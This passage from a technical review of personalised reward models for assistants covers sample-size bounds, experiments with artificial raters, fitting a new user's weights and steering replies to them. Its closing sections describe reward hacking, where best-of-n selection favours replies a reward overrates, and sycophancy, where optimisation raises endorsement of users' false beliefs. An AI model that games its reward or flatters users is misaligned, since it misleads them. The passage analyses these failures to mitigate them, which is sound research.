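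Folding in adaptation also changes the best use of a budget. Suppose fitting a person's weights takes 30 answers, and further answers from the same person measure the loss. Each rater now costs 30 answers before contributing anything to the average. With the variances assumed above, 10,000 answers give these bounds for a fixed set of features:

| Raters | Answers used to fit weights | Further answers each | Bound |
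|---|---|---|---|
| 322 | 30 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 256 | 30 | 9 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.053 |

The best number of further answers per rater is about √(c × V_within/V_between), where c is the fixed cost of a rater measured in comparisons. Here c is 30 and the result is about nine. Recruitment and training costs would raise c and favour more answers per rater. It therefore still makes sense to prefer many raters, but to ask each of them more than one question.

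### At least K comparisons per user

Research on recommending items from a fixed catalogue gives a more direct answer for users already in the data. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) study the same setting as Lu and Negahban, a rank-K table of users' scores for items. Such a table contains about K × (users + items) free numbers, or K(1 + items/users) per user. The paper proves that each user must make about this many comparisons, and that this many are enough up to a squared logarithmic factor.

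With eight features, 1,000 users and 10,000 items, the formula gives 88 comparisons per user. With a million users, it gives just over eight. Adding users reduces how much each one must contribute to learning about the items, but each user still needs at least K comparisons because nobody else's answers determine that user's own weights. These figures show how the requirement scales but aren't recruitment targets, because the squared logarithm is about 87 in the smaller example and both results contain unspecified constants.

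In the setting of Park, Zhang and colleagues, if the number of comparisons per user is fixed, the error stays above a positive level no matter how many users join. The bound of Barreto and colleagues shrinks to zero as raters are added, even with one comparison per rater (n = 1). Both results are correct because they concern different errors. The first is the error in learning every user's preferences, and the second is the error in using the data to evaluate a model that is already fixed.

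The catalogue theorem assumes that no combination of user and item turns up much more often than the rest, and it doesn't cover new users or new items. For an assistant, a developer can get a rough equivalent by replacing the number of items with D, the length of the embedding, which gives K(1 + D/N) comparisons per rater for N raters. With K = 8 and D = 4,096, the earlier figure of about 41 comparisons per rater for 1,000 raters rises to 336 for 100 raters and falls to 11 for 10,000. This estimate only counts the model's unknowns and is not a theorem, but it shows why a small pool needs many more comparisons from each rater.

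### Guarantees for features computed from text

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers the case in which N raters judge n pairs each. Its theorems bound how much reward a user loses when the assistant acts on a cautious version of the estimates instead of following the best policy for that user.

For features that are linear in the embedding, the square of this loss is at most proportional to

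K²(1 + D/N)/n + K/n,

leaving out logarithms, a regularisation term and a factor for how well the compared replies cover those the best policy would produce. The part containing D/N comes from learning the features, and more raters reduce it. The K/n comes from learning the user's own weights, and more raters leave it unchanged. With K = 8, D = 4,096 and 1,000 raters, the two parts are 326/n and 8/n.

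A new user who gives n answers gets essentially the same guarantee. Park, Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can bring the square of the loss below a constant times K/n, so halving the loss takes four times as many answers from each person. Their upper bound exceeds this minimum by a factor of about K even with unlimited raters, a gap they leave to future work. The constants are also large. The multiplier on the K/n part can be about 90 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and can exceed 160,000 if they lie between −3 and 3.

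The theorems rest on four assumptions:

- **The model is correct.** Some set of features in the class, combined with suitable weights, gives every rater's exact reward.
- **Raters are diverse in every direction.** The smallest squared singular value of the table of weights must be at least proportional to N/K, which is 125 for 1,000 raters and eight features. If only ten raters care about some feature, with weights of about 1, this value is at most about 10.
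- **The features are unique up to rotation.** Any two sets of features that predict nearly the same rewards must be close to rotations of each other on every response. Park, Liu and colleagues prove this for linear features with an orthonormal matrix. Neural networks can agree on the training text and differ elsewhere, so the assumption is much less secure for them.
- **Sample averages are accurate.** Covariances of the features in the sample must be within 10% of their true values. For linear features, this takes a number of pairs roughly proportional to D. The algorithm builds its confidence sets from each rater's own pairs, so the condition may have to hold rater by rater, which would mean thousands of comparisons from everyone.

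A lemma in a later paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), can't hold as stated, though it appears to remove the need for comparisons from each person. The paper considers groups of raters whose membership is known, and gives each group its own weights on shared features. The lemma bounds every group's error by a quantity that falls with the total number of comparisons from all groups. But a group that has given no answers could have any weights, however many comparisons the other groups supply.

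Their experiments do show when sharing features helps a small group. In one, a simulated majority wanted short, correct solutions to school maths problems, and a simulated minority wanted correct solutions with elaborate, Socratic explanations. When the minority made up 1% of the data, training with shared features gave a minority score of 0.31, compared with 0.24 for separate reward models. At 20%, the separate models did better, with 0.30 against 0.27. The individual figures are noisy, since the separate models scored only 0.14 at 5%, below their result at 1%. The pattern is still plausible, because a group with plenty of data needs other groups' data less and can do worse by sharing.

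Kang (2026) obtains a much faster rate by assuming that, for every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed amount. Once the estimates are accurate enough to pick the best response every time, the loss is zero. The probability of picking a worse response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Reducing the expected loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as much data under a 1/√n rate, but only a fixed number of additional comparisons under Kang's.

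That fixed number can be huge. It depends on how closely the model fits the choices compared with the best-fitting alternative that would lead to worse responses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the difference in average loss is 0.01, Kang's formula gives about 43 million additional comparisons. The theorems also require a gap between responses, which is doubtful for an assistant because two summaries may differ by one comma. Kang proposes treating imperceptible differences as ties. The theorems cover only a finite set of users who all appear in the data, so they don't apply to users who arrive later.

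Kang also proves that diversity among users is necessary for the fast rate, and that weights spanning all K dimensions are sufficient. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, the assistant's mistakes became rare within 200,000 rounds, or 20,000 choices per user. The simulation generated choices from the theorem's model and ran each setting once.

### An experiment with artificial raters

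In a 2025 experiment, Barreto and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the data, using artificial users whose preferences they set. They took 60,829 training examples and 985 test examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with pairs of responses. For each response they computed 13 features, including length, the share of adverbs and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, with a weight of 1 or −1, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. A user always picks the response with the higher weighted sum of features.

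The model was a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters. It had no access to the 13 features and had to learn its own from the choices. Barreto and colleagues then fitted weights for 500 new users and predicted their choices on the test examples. By default, they used 60 raters, a 70% chance that a user likes each feature, and 30 answers from each new user.

As the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, accuracy for new users rose, while training accuracy for the raters themselves tended to fall because the model had more sets of preferences to fit. This suggests that with few raters, the model can learn features that suit them but don't carry over to other people.

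This test doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so each rater supplied about as many comparisons as before and models with more raters had more comparisons in total. A direct test would split the same 10,000 comparisons among 100, 300 or 1,000 raters and compare accuracy on new people.

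As expected, a single reward model became less accurate as users' tastes diverged. The personalised model lost almost no accuracy when it had 32 or more learned features. It also performed better than the single model when raters and new users came from populations with different levels of agreement. The useful number of learned features, K, exceeded the 13 features that generated the choices, presumably because the network learned those 13 imperfectly and the extra features helped to compensate.

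With 32 features, accuracy depended on the number of answers from the new user as follows. The single reward model scored 63%.

| Answers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 57% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 78% | 78% | 79% |

With five answers or fewer, personalised predictions were worse than predictions that ignored the user's identity. Personalisation achieved most of its gain by 30 answers, though the 99% confidence interval at that point is wide (±8 percentage points).

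Learning the features from labelled raters also seemed to improve accuracy. When Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of the single reward model to ten answers from each new user, accuracy stayed at 63%, compared with 71% using the features learned from labelled raters. But the last layer has 1,024 weights to fit, while the personalised model has 32, so the features may not account for the whole difference.

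### What artificial raters leave out

The model needs far fewer comparisons from artificial raters who never make mistakes than from people. Identifying one of 8,192 equally likely users takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers, since each answer can at best halve the possibilities. If a user picks the preferred response only 82% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.32 bits of information, and the minimum rises to about 41. Real users can also hold a preference weakly or strongly, so the model has to distinguish more than two values per weight.

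The raters could also give any number of judgements. With the default settings, training used 192,000 judgements from 60 raters, or about 3,200 each. The experiment therefore shows what the model can learn from thousands of judgements per rater, but not how it performs when a rater gives only 20 or 50.

The artificial population fits the linear model by construction. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same 13 features, with weights that are fixed over time and independent of one another. Correlated tastes could make the task easier, because fewer dimensions would describe most people, or harder, because criteria that usually go together are difficult to separate.

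Barreto and colleagues made the test somewhat more realistic by using public reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on another dataset. They trained on all but one rater, then predicted the remaining rater's choices after seeing 50 of its answers. The personalised model matched or beat the single reward model in most cases, even though it was trained on only seven or nine raters. However, they had removed every example on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, which left more disagreement than in the original data. A reward model also averages over many people and gives the same answer every time, so this test doesn't measure the effect of human inconsistency either.

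## Learning a new user's weights from a few answers

With the features frozen, finding a new user's K weights from her choices is an easy logistic regression. But if she answers only ten questions, the estimate depends heavily on the developer's prior assumptions and on which questions she saw.

### Logistic regression with a penalty

For each answer s, let Δφ_s be the features of the reply she chose minus those of the reply she rejected. Adaptation finds the weights w that minimise

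−Σ_s log σ(w·Δφ_s) + (β/2)‖w − m‖².

The first term is the same loss as in joint fitting. The second is the usual penalty of strength β, but it pulls the weights towards a centre m, which need not be zero. Both terms are convex, and the penalty curves upwards in every direction, so there is exactly one minimum and any standard method will find it.

At that minimum,

w = m + (1/β) Σ_s (1 − p_s)Δφ_s,

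where p_s is the probability that the fitted model gives to her choice in answer s. Each answer pulls the weights towards the features of the chosen reply, and surprising choices pull hardest. If both replies were equally formal in every question, her weight on formality stays at the centre.

Shenfeld and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood, but in their printed objective they add the penalty when they should subtract it. The printed formula has no maximum, because the penalty grows with the square of the weights while the log-likelihood falls only in proportion to their size. The curvature matrix they use later has the correct sign, so this looks like a misprint.

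### What the model assumes before the first answer

If m = 0, the model initially gives a new user a 50% chance of preferring either reply in any pair. Setting m to the average of the raters' weights instead makes the first predictions roughly those of a single reward model. This should avoid much of the early loss of accuracy that Barreto and colleagues found with five answers or fewer.

Suppose the average weight on brevity is 2, β is 1, and a new user picks the longer of two replies that differ by one unit of brevity. With the centre at zero, her estimated weight becomes −0.40, and the model gives her a 40% chance of picking the briefer reply next time. With the centre at 2, the weight falls only to 1.23 and the chance is still 77%. She would have to pick the longer reply four times in a row before the estimate reached zero. Centring on the average helps most new users, because one answer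 is weak evidence, but it delays personalisation for people with unusual tastes.

The raters' weights can also guide the choice of β. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with mean m and variance 1/β for each weight. If the raters' weights on brevity have a variance of 4, β should be 0.25, and a single choice of the longer reply then moves the estimate from 2 to 0.

A developer can instead use the penalty ½(w − m)ᵀC⁻¹(w − m), where C is the covariance matrix of the raters' weights. If raters who like brevity tend to dislike formality, an answer about brevity then also shifts the estimate for formality. With this penalty, the predictions are the same whichever equivalent set of learned features the developer uses, because C changes with the features. Its weakness is that C is computed from estimated weights, which are noisy and already shrunk by the training penalty.

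### Choosing the next question

PReF asks its first question at random. After each answer it refits the weights and computes the matrix

H = Σ_s σ′(w·Δφ_s)Δφ_sΔφ_sᵀ + βI,

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 when the model considers an answer a toss-up and approaches zero when the answer is nearly certain. H measures how sharply the objective curves around the current estimate. In a direction with high curvature, other weights would fit much worse, so the estimate is precise. The uncertainty of a candidate pair is

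√(ΔφᵀH⁻¹Δφ),

which is roughly the standard error of its predicted reward difference. PReF asks about the pair with the largest value.

Suppose the penalty is 1 and a user answers two questions, each offering replies that differ only by one unit of brevity. If she picks the briefer reply once and the longer reply once, her estimated weights are zero and each question adds 0.25 to the curvature for brevity, so H is diag(1.5, 1). The uncertainty is √(1/1.5) ≈ 0.82 for another pair that differs only by one unit of brevity, and 1 for a pair that differs only by one unit of formality. The next question should therefore vary formality.

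The rule needs a limit on the size of the feature difference. A pair that differs by one unit on both features has an uncertainty of 1.29, which is higher than for formality alone only because the difference is larger. Shenfeld and colleagues fix the length and choose the best direction, which is the eigenvector ν of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. They then use the language model to generate one reply with features close to ν/2 and another close to −ν/2.

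The reward difference can be uncertain even when the answer is predictable. If the predicted difference is 4, the model already gives the likelier choice a probability of 98%, and the answer adds only about a fourteenth as much to H as a toss-up with the same feature difference would. This rarely matters when the centre is zero, because the estimate is also near zero in any direction that the questions haven't explored. It can matter when the centre is the average user, because a new user might then get a question about whether they like brevity when almost everybody does. Multiplying the squared uncertainty by σ′ corrects for this. Using C⁻¹ in place of βI also helps, because the first questions then concern the features on which raters disagree most.

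### What supports PReF's rule

Shenfeld and colleagues derive the rule from a confidence set, a region that contains the true weights with high probability. They define a pair's uncertainty as the largest error in its predicted reward difference over that region. Computing this error over the tightest known region for logistic regression is impractical because it requires H at every candidate set of weights, so they calculate H only at the current estimate.

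The proof has to enlarge the region to keep the guarantee. The paper states that the enlargement grows as e^K, where K is the number of features, which is about 400 for six features and 3,000 for eight. The steps of the proof imply a factor that also grows with the number of answers. The factor is the same for every pair at a given point, so it doesn't affect which question comes next, but it makes the guarantee far too loose to show that 15 answers are enough.

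The support for the rule is therefore experimental. In one test, 15 chosen questions gave predictions as good as those from more than 40 random ones. But GPT-4o simulated all the users, and people may be less consistent, especially when two replies differ in an unfamiliar mixture of qualities. Shenfeld and colleagues also asked 28 volunteers 15 chosen questions each. They gave no volunteers random questions for comparison, so that study doesn't show whether choosing the questions helps with real people.

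### Meta reward modelling

Instead of averaging the raters' weights to get a starting point, a developer can train the starting point directly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, call this meta reward modelling. They use 10% of each rater's training comparisons to imitate a new user's first answers, and the other 90% to check the result. Training repeats three steps:

1. Start from shared weights w₀ and take one gradient step to fit the rater's first answers.
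2. Measure how well the new weights predict the rater's other choices.
3. Adjust w₀ and the features to improve those predictions.

Suppose the starting weights w₀ are (2, 0) for brevity and formality, and Ana picks a casual reply over an equally long one that is one unit more formal. A plain gradient step of size 0.5 moves her weights to (2, −0.25). Training then tests these weights on her other choices. If many raters need a larger correction, training can scale up the formality feature so that the same step has more effect.

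The gradient step acts much like the penalty described earlier. A step of size α minimises a linear approximation to the loss plus (1/2α)‖w − w₀‖², so w₀ is the centre and 1/α is the strength β. Cai and colleagues use a step size of 0.001 on PRISM, with an optimiser that rescales gradients. Such a small step changes a predicted choice only if the starting weights are tiny or the features nearly cancel out, though training could produce either condition.

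The test of different values of K, the number of features, also suggests that the personal weights contribute little. Accuracy improved only slightly when K rose from one to two, and adding more features made no clear difference. With one feature, changing a user's weight cannot change which reply the model picks unless the weight changes sign. The model with K = 1 is therefore close to a single reward for everybody, yet it did nearly as well as the models with more features.

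The second part of the method gives more influence to raters whom the model predicts badly. It multiplies each rater's loss L by σ((L − τ)/0.5), where the threshold τ is the median rater loss in the batch. The multiplier is 0.73 for a rater whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9% to 64.5%. Removing the learned start lowered it to 63.1%.

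Cai and colleagues report accuracies of 38%, 44% and 53% for the worst-predicted tenth, fifth and half of new users, and describe these users as hard to learn. Chance alone could produce almost the same figures. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user had nine test comparisons (about the average in another version of PRISM), the figures would be 37%, 42% and 53%. The results are therefore weak evidence that some users are harder to predict, and the extra weighting may partly respond to noise.

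### Variational reward factorisation

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* replaces the fitting step with a trained network, called an encoder, that computes a user's weights from her comparisons. The method represents the user as a normal distribution over positions in a 64-dimensional space, then derives a single list of weights from that distribution. It doesn't keep a distribution over the weights themselves.

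The encoder first turns each comparison i into a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². In each dimension, it combines them by

μ_u = Σ_i(μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ_i(1/σ_i²), σ_u² = 1 / Σ_i(1/σ_i²).

If one answer gives a mean of 1 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of 0 with variance 0.25, the second counts four times as much because its variance is a quarter as large. The combined mean and variance are both 0.2.

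Each feature also has a learned normal distribution in the same space. The encoder measures the distance d_k between the user's distribution and that of feature k, using both their means and their spreads, and sets the weight w_k in proportion to exp(−d_k/τ_d). The weights are non-negative and sum to one. For two features at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 if τ_d is 0.1, and 0.57 and 0.43 if τ_d is 1, so the choice of τ_d strongly affects how specialised a user appears.

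According to the paper, users with few answers or varied preferences should have greater uncertainty. The formula handles the first case, because σ_u² shrinks with every answer, but it doesn't capture disagreement between answers. Two answers with variances of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5 whether their means are 1 and −1 or both 1. A user with varied tastes can have a larger σ_u² only if the encoder, which processes her answers one at a time, assigns them larger variances.

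A second measure of uncertainty makes the predicted probabilities more cautious. It is the variance of the feature differences, weighted by the user's weights:

v = Σ_k w_k(Δφ_k − w·Δφ)².

The model then predicts a choice with probability σ(w·Δφ/√(1 + πv/8)). For weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a feature difference of (3, −1), the reward difference is 1 and v is 4, so the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.65. But v measures how much the features disagree about a pair, so a user known to value both features equally gets the same reduction as one whose equal weights are a guess.

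The encoder did well with artificial users whose tastes were mixtures of ten reward models. In the most varied population, it predicted 95% of new users' choices from nine answers each, compared with 91% for a single reward, 89% for LoRe and 81% for PReF. PReF reached 94% for the users in its training data, who had each given 45 answers, so its features were adequate and its lower accuracy for new users came largely from fitting weights to nine answers.

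Encoders can also stop improving as answers accumulate. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test with artificial users, VPL, an encoder method from 2024, scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF's fitted weights scored 77%, 83% and 85% at the same points. An encoder is faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds per user against roughly 100 for fitting, but a user waiting for a reply wouldn't notice the difference.

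### How much the two methods gain on PRISM

Both 2026 methods have results for new users in PRISM:

| | Meta reward modelling | Variational reward factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | Embeddings from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters |
| Features (K) | 2 | 12 |
| Users | 1,287, half of them new | 1,246, half of them new |
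| Repeated runs | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy of a single reward | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| Accuracy of the method | 64.9% | 61.6% |

The two accuracies aren't comparable because the networks and the selected comparisons differ. Each method's gain over its own single reward is small, at 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2%, but that figure uses newer embeddings than the 64.2% figure.

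The gain from variational reward factorisation depends heavily on its training loss. Without the term that reduces probabilities when v is large, accuracy for new users fell to 58.1%, below that of the single reward. The full method also predicted probabilities closer to the actual frequencies, with an average gap over all users of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single reward. Simply dividing all of the single model's reward differences by a constant might achieve some of that improvement.

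Neither paper tests the obvious simple baseline, logistic regression regularised towards the average rater's weights, so it is unclear whether the learned start or the encoder improves on sensible use of the population mean.

The code that Bose and colleagues released for preparing PRISM contains a flaw, but neither paper reports using it. Cai and colleagues follow LoRe's choice of datasets but don't say whose code prepared them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* describes its own procedure, which takes a demographically balanced subset of users and pairs the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies in each interaction. This pairing leaves out replies with closer ratings, between which a user's preference is harder to predict.

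### Asking which feature mattered

Asking which features a user prefers can make up for pairs of replies that vary too little, and the curvature matrix H measures how much the answers add. Suppose two replies differ by one unit on both brevity and formality, the penalty is 1, and both weights are still zero. The user's choice between the replies raises the curvature from 1 to 1.5 for the sum of the two weights but leaves it at 1 for their difference. If she also says which reply she prefers for length and which for tone, the curvature rises to 1.75 for the sum and 1.25 for the difference.

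Robotics researchers had already combined such questions with active selection. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added questions about features to comparisons of robot behaviour and developed a method for choosing what to ask next. Peng and colleagues fit the two kinds of answer together by minimising

(1 − b) × (loss on choices) + b × (loss on feature answers),

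and found that b = 0.5 worked best. The feature loss is the usual logistic loss applied to one feature at a time.

Peng and colleagues warn that their other technique, swapping features the user didn't mention, may be hard to apply to text, because it is difficult to rewrite two replies so that they exchange only their levels of toxicity. A linear latent-preference model with frozen features doesn't need the rewritten replies, because swapping a feature reverses the sign of its entry in Δφ. If a user mentions two of eight features, swapping the other six in every combination gives 64 versions of one answer. Treating these versions as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence about the two features she mentioned, so each needs less weight than a separate answer would get.

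Their user study of 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gives only limited reassurance about effort. People who judged every feature found it harder to describe their preferences, and took longer, than people who only compared examples. People who judged every feature and also described the important ones in words showed no significant increase in either, although they had more to do. Groups this small could easily fail to reveal a moderate difference. The participants also followed tastes the researchers had assigned, so the study doesn't show how well people can identify the reasons for their own choices.

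### Learning from ordinary use

Most users won't complete a questionnaire, so a developer may prefer to learn from what they already do, such as pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, asking for another version, or editing the reply. In that case, the assistant selects what the user sees, usually something it predicts she will like.

The assistant may be unable to correct a mistaken weight if the versions it offers don't differ in that feature. Suppose the average user mildly likes formality, so Ana's estimated weight on it starts at 0.5, although her true weight is −1. The assistant writes formally, and when she asks for another version, it writes formally again. The difference in formality between versions is always zero, so her estimated weight stays at 0.5 however many she rejects.

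The remedy is to explore. PReF's rule asks the most informative question without regard to how good the replies are, which is reasonable in a short questionnaire but annoying in daily use. A common compromise adds a bonus for uncertainty to each reply's predicted reward:

w·φ + c√(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

Suppose the estimated weights are (0.7, 0), H is diag(1.5, 1), and the candidate replies have features (1, 0) and (0.8, 1). Without the bonus, the first reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.56. With c = 0.5, the second scores higher, 1.16 to 1.11, and the user's reaction to it gives the assistant its first evidence about formality.

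Choosing which replies to show a user based on her recorded answers doesn't invalidate the logistic regression, because the choice rule still gives the right probability for each reaction to the replies shown. Missing reactions are a bigger problem. Suppose Ana likes 80% of replies, but rates only 2% of the replies she likes and 20% of those she dislikes. About 71% of her ratings are then negative. If her chance of rating a reply depends only on whether she liked it, the missing ratings shift the log-odds of a thumbs-up by a constant, ln(0.02/0.2) = −2.3. A constant term in the regression absorbs this shift, so it doesn't bias her estimated weights. If she also tends to leave long replies unrated, the estimated weight on length will be wrong.

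Some actions are also ambiguous. Ana may ask for another version because the first was too formal or because it contained an error. Unless the features include accuracy, the model will attribute her dissatisfaction to whatever else differed between the versions. Cai and colleagues leave active questions and such behavioural signals to future work.

Testing an exploration strategy on past data requires ratings of replies that the assistant would not have shown. PRISM has these because its participants were asked to rate several replies to the same prompt. *PEARL* (2026) uses them to compare methods for choosing among four replies, with and without exploration. It keeps only the 18.5% of interactions that have four replies and a gap of more than 0.3 between the highest and lowest ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, though it reports that lower thresholds don't materially change the results. Because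 participants were asked for these ratings, they are less noisy than thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks and rewrites.

A user's tastes can also change over several months. Giving less weight to old answers lets the model adapt, but it also discards good evidence about tastes that have stayed the same. If Ana starts a job that requires formal emails, the assistant should forget her old answers about formality and keep those about brevity. *PEARL* is designed for this kind of partial change.

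## Producing responses that fit the learned weights

Once a developer has estimated a user's weights, the assistant has to write replies that score well on them. Training a separate language model for each user would be too expensive, so developers use one model, or a few, for all users and adjust the output to each person.

### What a developer can prepare in advance

Let ψ(x) be the average features of the replies that a language model gives to prompt x. User u's average reward from those replies is then w_u·ψ(x), because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A developer can measure ψ in advance and work out how much the user would like the model as soon as her weights are known.

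Suppose a terse model averages (2, 0) on brevity and formality, and a formal model averages (0, 2). Ana, with weights (2, −1), gets an average reward of 4 from the terse model and −2 from the formal one. David, with weights (0, 1), gets 0 and 2. The developer can give Ana the terse model and David the formal one without further training. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this may be the main reason to choose a linear reward, since reinforcement learning already has methods for building a good policy from parts prepared in advance when the weights become known only at deployment.

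Combining prepared parts doesn't always give the best result. Ana would most like replies that are both brief and casual, but neither of the two models writes them.

### Three steering methods

**Best-of-n selection** generates n candidate replies, computes their features and returns the one with the highest w_u·φ. It works even when the developer can reach the model only through a public interface. It can make a reply at most n times as likely as the model alone would. Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking of candidates the same, so only their direction matters.

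**Value-guided decoding** changes the reply as the model writes it. For each possible next word fragment, a second network estimates the features the finished reply would have, on average, if the model chose that fragment. The developer multiplies the fragment's original probability by exp(βw_u·ψ), where ψ is now this estimate and β sets the strength of the steering, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

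Suppose an email is equally likely to open with "Hi" or "Dear Sir", and the finished emails average −1 and 1 on formality but are equally brief. With β = 1, Ana's chance of getting "Hi" rises from 50% to 88%, while David's falls to 12%. If Ana had answered the questionnaire in a hurry and her estimated weights had come out half as large, her chance of "Hi" would be only 73%. These figures are approximate because they assume that the original model will write the rest of the reply, but the developer will steer that part too.

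**Parameter merging** combines several fine-tuned models into one. *Personalized Soups* (2024) trains separate models for different dimensions of preference, then merges their parameters. In the simplest version, each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the separate models. A language model's output isn't linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of a terse model and a formal one may not produce replies halfway between theirs. Negative weights are also awkward to handle, so to serve Ana, a developer would do better to train a casual model than to subtract a formal one.

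The methods differ in where the cost falls:

| Method | Prepared once | Needed for each user | Cost of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A network that scores features | K weights | n full replies, each scored |
| Value-guided decoding | A network that predicts the features of unfinished replies | K weights | One reply, plus value estimates at every step |
| Parameter merging | One fine-tuned model per dimension | A merged model | One ordinary reply |

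### Tests of personalised replies

Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-n on the prompts in UltraFeedback's test set. Two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, each wrote 20 replies to every prompt. A personalised model with 32 features, fitted to 30 answers from each artificial user, picked one reply, and a single reward model picked another. The researchers compared the two picks using the user's true score on the 13 original features.

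The personalised picks consistently beat the single model's picks, and their share of wins grew as the number of candidates, n, rose to 40. This is encouraging because the candidates came from different models from those that wrote the training responses. Some of the growth is automatic, though, because both methods must pick the same reply when there is only one candidate, and draws become rarer as n rises. The test also compares the two methods only with each other, so it can't show whether the personalised picks keep improving as n grows.

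Shenfeld and colleagues used value-guided decoding with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They had GPT-4o play the users by role-playing people from PRISM, and a language model also judged the results. PReF's replies beat the model's ordinary replies 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. Replies based on system prompts (standing instructions) that the PRISM participants had written for themselves won 61.9% of the time.

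These win rates overstate the benefit of personalisation, because steering towards a single reward also improves replies. Shenfeld and colleagues put PReF's advantage over a single reward at around 10% on this dataset, which implies that the single reward won roughly 70% of the time, more often than the written prompts did. They also chose controversial prompts, on which people are more likely to disagree. Participants wrote their instructions once, without seeing the effect, so the comparison is little evidence of how well a prompt would do if the user could revise it.

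The most direct evidence comes from the 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 questions to set their weights and then saw 15 more prompts with two replies, one from GPT-4o and one personalised. They preferred the personalised reply in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which fits the differences between volunteers. Some preferred the personalised reply almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

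Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it revise its reply many times to fit randomly chosen traits, such as "engaging" and "confident", and used the volunteer's weights to pick a revision. The volunteers may therefore have liked revised replies in general, or traits that appeal to most people. Showing each volunteer a revision picked with somebody else's weights would have separated these effects from personalisation. GPT-4o's original reply was also limited to one short paragraph, so it wasn't quite what an ordinary user would see. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and the appendix breaks down results for only 25 of them.

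### How selection magnifies errors in the weights

An assistant that picks the reply with the highest estimated reward favours replies whose reward it overestimates. If the estimated weights are w + e, where e is the error, the assistant maximises w·φ + e·φ, so it favours replies with a large error term e·φ as well as replies the user would like.

The damage is greatest in directions that the user's comparisons didn't cover. When every pair has Δφ = (1, 1), as in the earlier example, Ana's choices are identical to David's. If the average user has David's weights, (0, 1), and the developer starts Ana's estimate there, it won't move however many such questions she answers.

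Now let the assistant choose among n new replies whose brevity and formality each follow a standard normal distribution. It picks the most formal one. The table gives Ana's average reward, compared with a reply picked at random:

| Candidates | Predicted gain | True gain if brevity and formality rise together | True gain if they vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | −1.03 |
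| 40 | 2.16 | 2.16 | −2.16 |

The wrong weights do no harm when the new replies resemble the ones Ana compared. But if brevity and formality vary separately in the new replies, every extra candidate raises the predicted reward and makes the outcome worse for her. Held-out accuracy on pairs like the ones she compared does not reveal this problem.

Errors in the features cause a similar problem, even if the weights are right. A network that scores brevity or tact well on ordinary text may give far too high a score to a few strange replies, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons while optimisation concentrates on responses that it greatly overrates. These responses can be repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated. *Inference-Time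 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n has this problem when n is large.

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues, which lowers a reply's score when its reward is uncertain, applies here too. The assistant subtracts the term that it would add in order to explore:

w·d − c√(dᵀH⁻¹d),

where d is the candidate's features minus those of a default reply, H is the curvature matrix from fitting the weights, and c sets the degree of caution. Suppose Ana has answered 20 of the questions above, with a penalty of 1, and one candidate has d = (1, 1) while another has d = (−1, 2). The estimated weights (0, 1) favour the second, by 2 to 1, although its true reward to Ana is −4. Its uncertainty is 2.13, compared with 0.48 for the first, because it moves in a direction that her questions never tested. With c = 1, the scores become 0.52 and −0.13, and the assistant picks the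 first.

This correction accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. To address the latter, a developer could train several networks and distrust replies on which they disagree. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Most of this research concerns a single reward for everyone. Developers should be more cautious with personal weights, because each user supplies so few answers.

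### Flattery

If people prefer replies that agree with them, a personalised reward may include a positive weight on agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes this worse. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief of the user's and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the model's replies whose reward is no higher than this one's. Best-of-n changes the rate of endorsement by

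n × Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹),

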